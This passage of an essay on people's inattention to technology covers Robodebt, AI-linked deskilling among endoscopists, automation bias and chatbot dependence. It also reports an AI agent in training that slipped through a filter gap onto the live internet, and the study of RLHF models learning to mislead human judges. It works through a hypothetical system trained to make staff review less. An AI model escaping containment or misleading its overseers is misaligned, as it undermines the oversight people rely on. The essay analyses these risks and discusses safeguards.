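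The public soon became aware of Robodebt, which newspapers were covering heavily by January 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes Peter Whiteford, a professor who warned about averaging that year and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that". People who received the letters knew something was wrong, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation. To disprove a debt, they might need payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The government gave way only after two recipients took it to the Federal Court in 2019.

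"Asleep" is mostly the wrong word. It fits the people who added a penalty without asking whether they could, but not the officials who hid the legal advice or the recipients, who knew what was happening but had very little power. During the nearly three years that the scheme continued after newspapers had explained the problem, more public attention alone would not have ended it.

### Polyps with and without AI

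People who understand a system when they adopt it may later stop understanding it if they lose the skill they need to check it. Losing a skill doesn't always matter. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a navigator with GPS can forget how to steer by the stars and be no worse off. But a doctor who works with AI is supposed to notice what it misses, and needs to keep the skill to do so.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that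 can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

That is a large drop in something that affects patients. But the study did not randomize doctors or patients, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The statistical uncertainty is also wide, ranging from a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

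| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Across all 13 doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about four points, so they do not rule out a modest loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, when the target was 100. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

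It is not yet clear whether AI makes endoscopists worse, because there is only one small study on each side. The danger seems clearer for people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

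Even skilled people may not use their skill when a machine has already offered an answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 46 percent. No patients were at risk, and the researchers had planted the errors, so radiologists may be more careful in a clinic. The result is still discouraging for anyone who relies on a human reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes.

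### "Should I shower or eat first"

Unlike the radiologists, who had no choice about seeing suggestions, chatbot users ask for them. Sharma and colleagues took their main sample of Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 8 percent of the conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of disempowering the user, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Some users asked what to text a partner, sent the suggested text word for word and came back for the next message. Users in the most dependent group asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first".

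In the conversations about moral judgments, nearly all of these users actively asked for a verdict, so they were not exactly inattentive. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since people also defer to doctors. They classify it as disempowering only if it leads someone to false beliefs or to actions against their own values.

The rare cases of actual harm are better evidence of ignorance. In about one conversation in 2,000, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Most of these users kept believing it, and users rated such conversations more highly than average. Users who had sent messages they regretted rated the conversations lower, because they had noticed the problem.

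The study also found that, among conversations users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. But the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether any individual became more dependent. The automated risk ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

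### Worried, and still building

Opinion surveys strongly suggest that the public has noticed AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in June 2025, half were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. These answers show unease, but they don't show that people have examined what they are adopting, since someone can worry about AI and still ask a chatbot whether to end a marriage.

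Some critics have plainly thought about AI. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers complained that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it. They counted more than a thousand signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. But signing takes a minute and gives the signers no authority over the company.

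OpenAI does have authority over its own models and used it several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company suspended internal access to a model that had failed in ways its tests had not caught. It then used the failures to write new tests.

The August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer. The company admitted that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

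On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in a filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, a written argument that the work was safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company's most advanced training now runs with no live internet access.

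These pauses cost money and delayed research, so OpenAI knew of the danger and did not neglect it. But it acted after something had gone wrong, and it decided for itself when to start again. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some work but that "neither is stopping". Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, thought the effort looked genuine but that market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

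Anthropic had already responded to that pressure. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace. People can disagree with this argument, but Anthropic was not sleepwalking, because it published its reasons for dropping the promise.

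A company that stays in the AI race may be unable to slow down alone, or it may simply prefer to keep racing. The two are hard to tell apart while each company can blame its competitors. But a company that really wants to slow down and can't do so alone should welcome a rule that binds all its competitors too. There is some sign of this. Axios reports that all the leading companies signed a letter on "pacing the frontier", and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among them, backed by governments. These are general statements, and lobbying for a particular law that would delay their own next model would be much stronger evidence.

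### Whether a machine can do it

Technological somnambulism is people's neglect of questions about technology, and a machine can't neglect those questions for them. So somnambulism can't be a literal mechanism in the way that selling patio heaters was. But an AI system could benefit from people's inattention and might learn to encourage it.

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that recommends 1,000 decisions a day, 50 of them wrong. The office scores the system by how many recommendations its staff leave unchanged. If staff read every file, they overturn 40 of the mistakes, and the system scores 960. If they read only one file in ten, they overturn about four, and it scores 996. Less careful review can therefore raise the score nearly as much as eliminating the mistakes that careful staff catch. If longer files or a more confident tone made staff read less, training on this score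 would reinforce both, even though nobody had asked for either. The office could remove this incentive to influence staff by having auditors decide a random sample of cases from scratch and scoring the system only on those.

Wen and colleagues found something similar in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on people's approval of the models' answers, then asked people to judge within a time limit whether answers were correct. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but not at the tasks, and the judges approved wrong answers more often than before. The judges were trying to check, but the training had made wrong answers harder to detect, so their mistakes came from ignorance rather than neglect. There seems to be no public case yet of an AI system that made its overseers check less because it benefited from less checking.

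For now, when people stop checking automated systems, they usually do so for their own reasons. In the Robodebt program, the department took compliance officers out of the process because the expected savings depended on it. An AI company would likewise save a good deal of computing power by monitoring its models less than OpenAI does, and its managers could see this without an AI pointing it out.

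### Unplugging AI

The Norwegian trial came close to Winner's method, in which people give up a technology for a while to learn what it has been doing. Pedersen and colleagues took the AI away and found that the doctors could still do the job. The experiment was safe because the doctors went back to working as they had a few years earlier. A national registry recorded the results in the same way throughout, which made the experiment informative.

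Where AI does the whole job, there may be no staff left to take over the work. An office that switched off its AI system two years after dismissing its staff would learn only that it could not function. To learn more, it would have to start the experiment before the staff left and keep it going. For instance, it could give a randomly chosen tenth of its cases to people working without AI and have auditors compare the results. This would cost perhaps a tenth of the old payroll, but the office would keep some people in practice and would notice if the AI system's decisions began to change. The arrangement resembles the deliberate inefficiency that Sahoo recommended for governments.

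Winner also considered some rules for choosing technologies, though he thought they sounded rather utopian. Under these rules, non-experts should be able to understand the systems that affect them, technologies should be easy to alter, and people choosing between two technologies should prefer the one that makes them less dependent. Robodebt would have failed the first rule because its debt notices explained nothing. An employer could apply the last rule by finding out, before signing a contract for an AI system, how many days it could operate if the system stopped working.

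OpenAI also learned things from its pauses that it had not learned while everything was running, such as where its monitoring had gaps. But a pause requires a working way to switch systems off, and according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the "kill switch failed" in September. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

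A harder problem is that companies increasingly use AI systems to monitor and defend against other AI systems. OpenAI already uses automated investigators to monitor its models, and it expects models soon to do most of its security work, "including defending against other models". If it then disconnected them all for a week, it would learn how much it depended on them, but it would lose most of its protection during that week. To try this safely, a company would first have to train enough people to do the security work.
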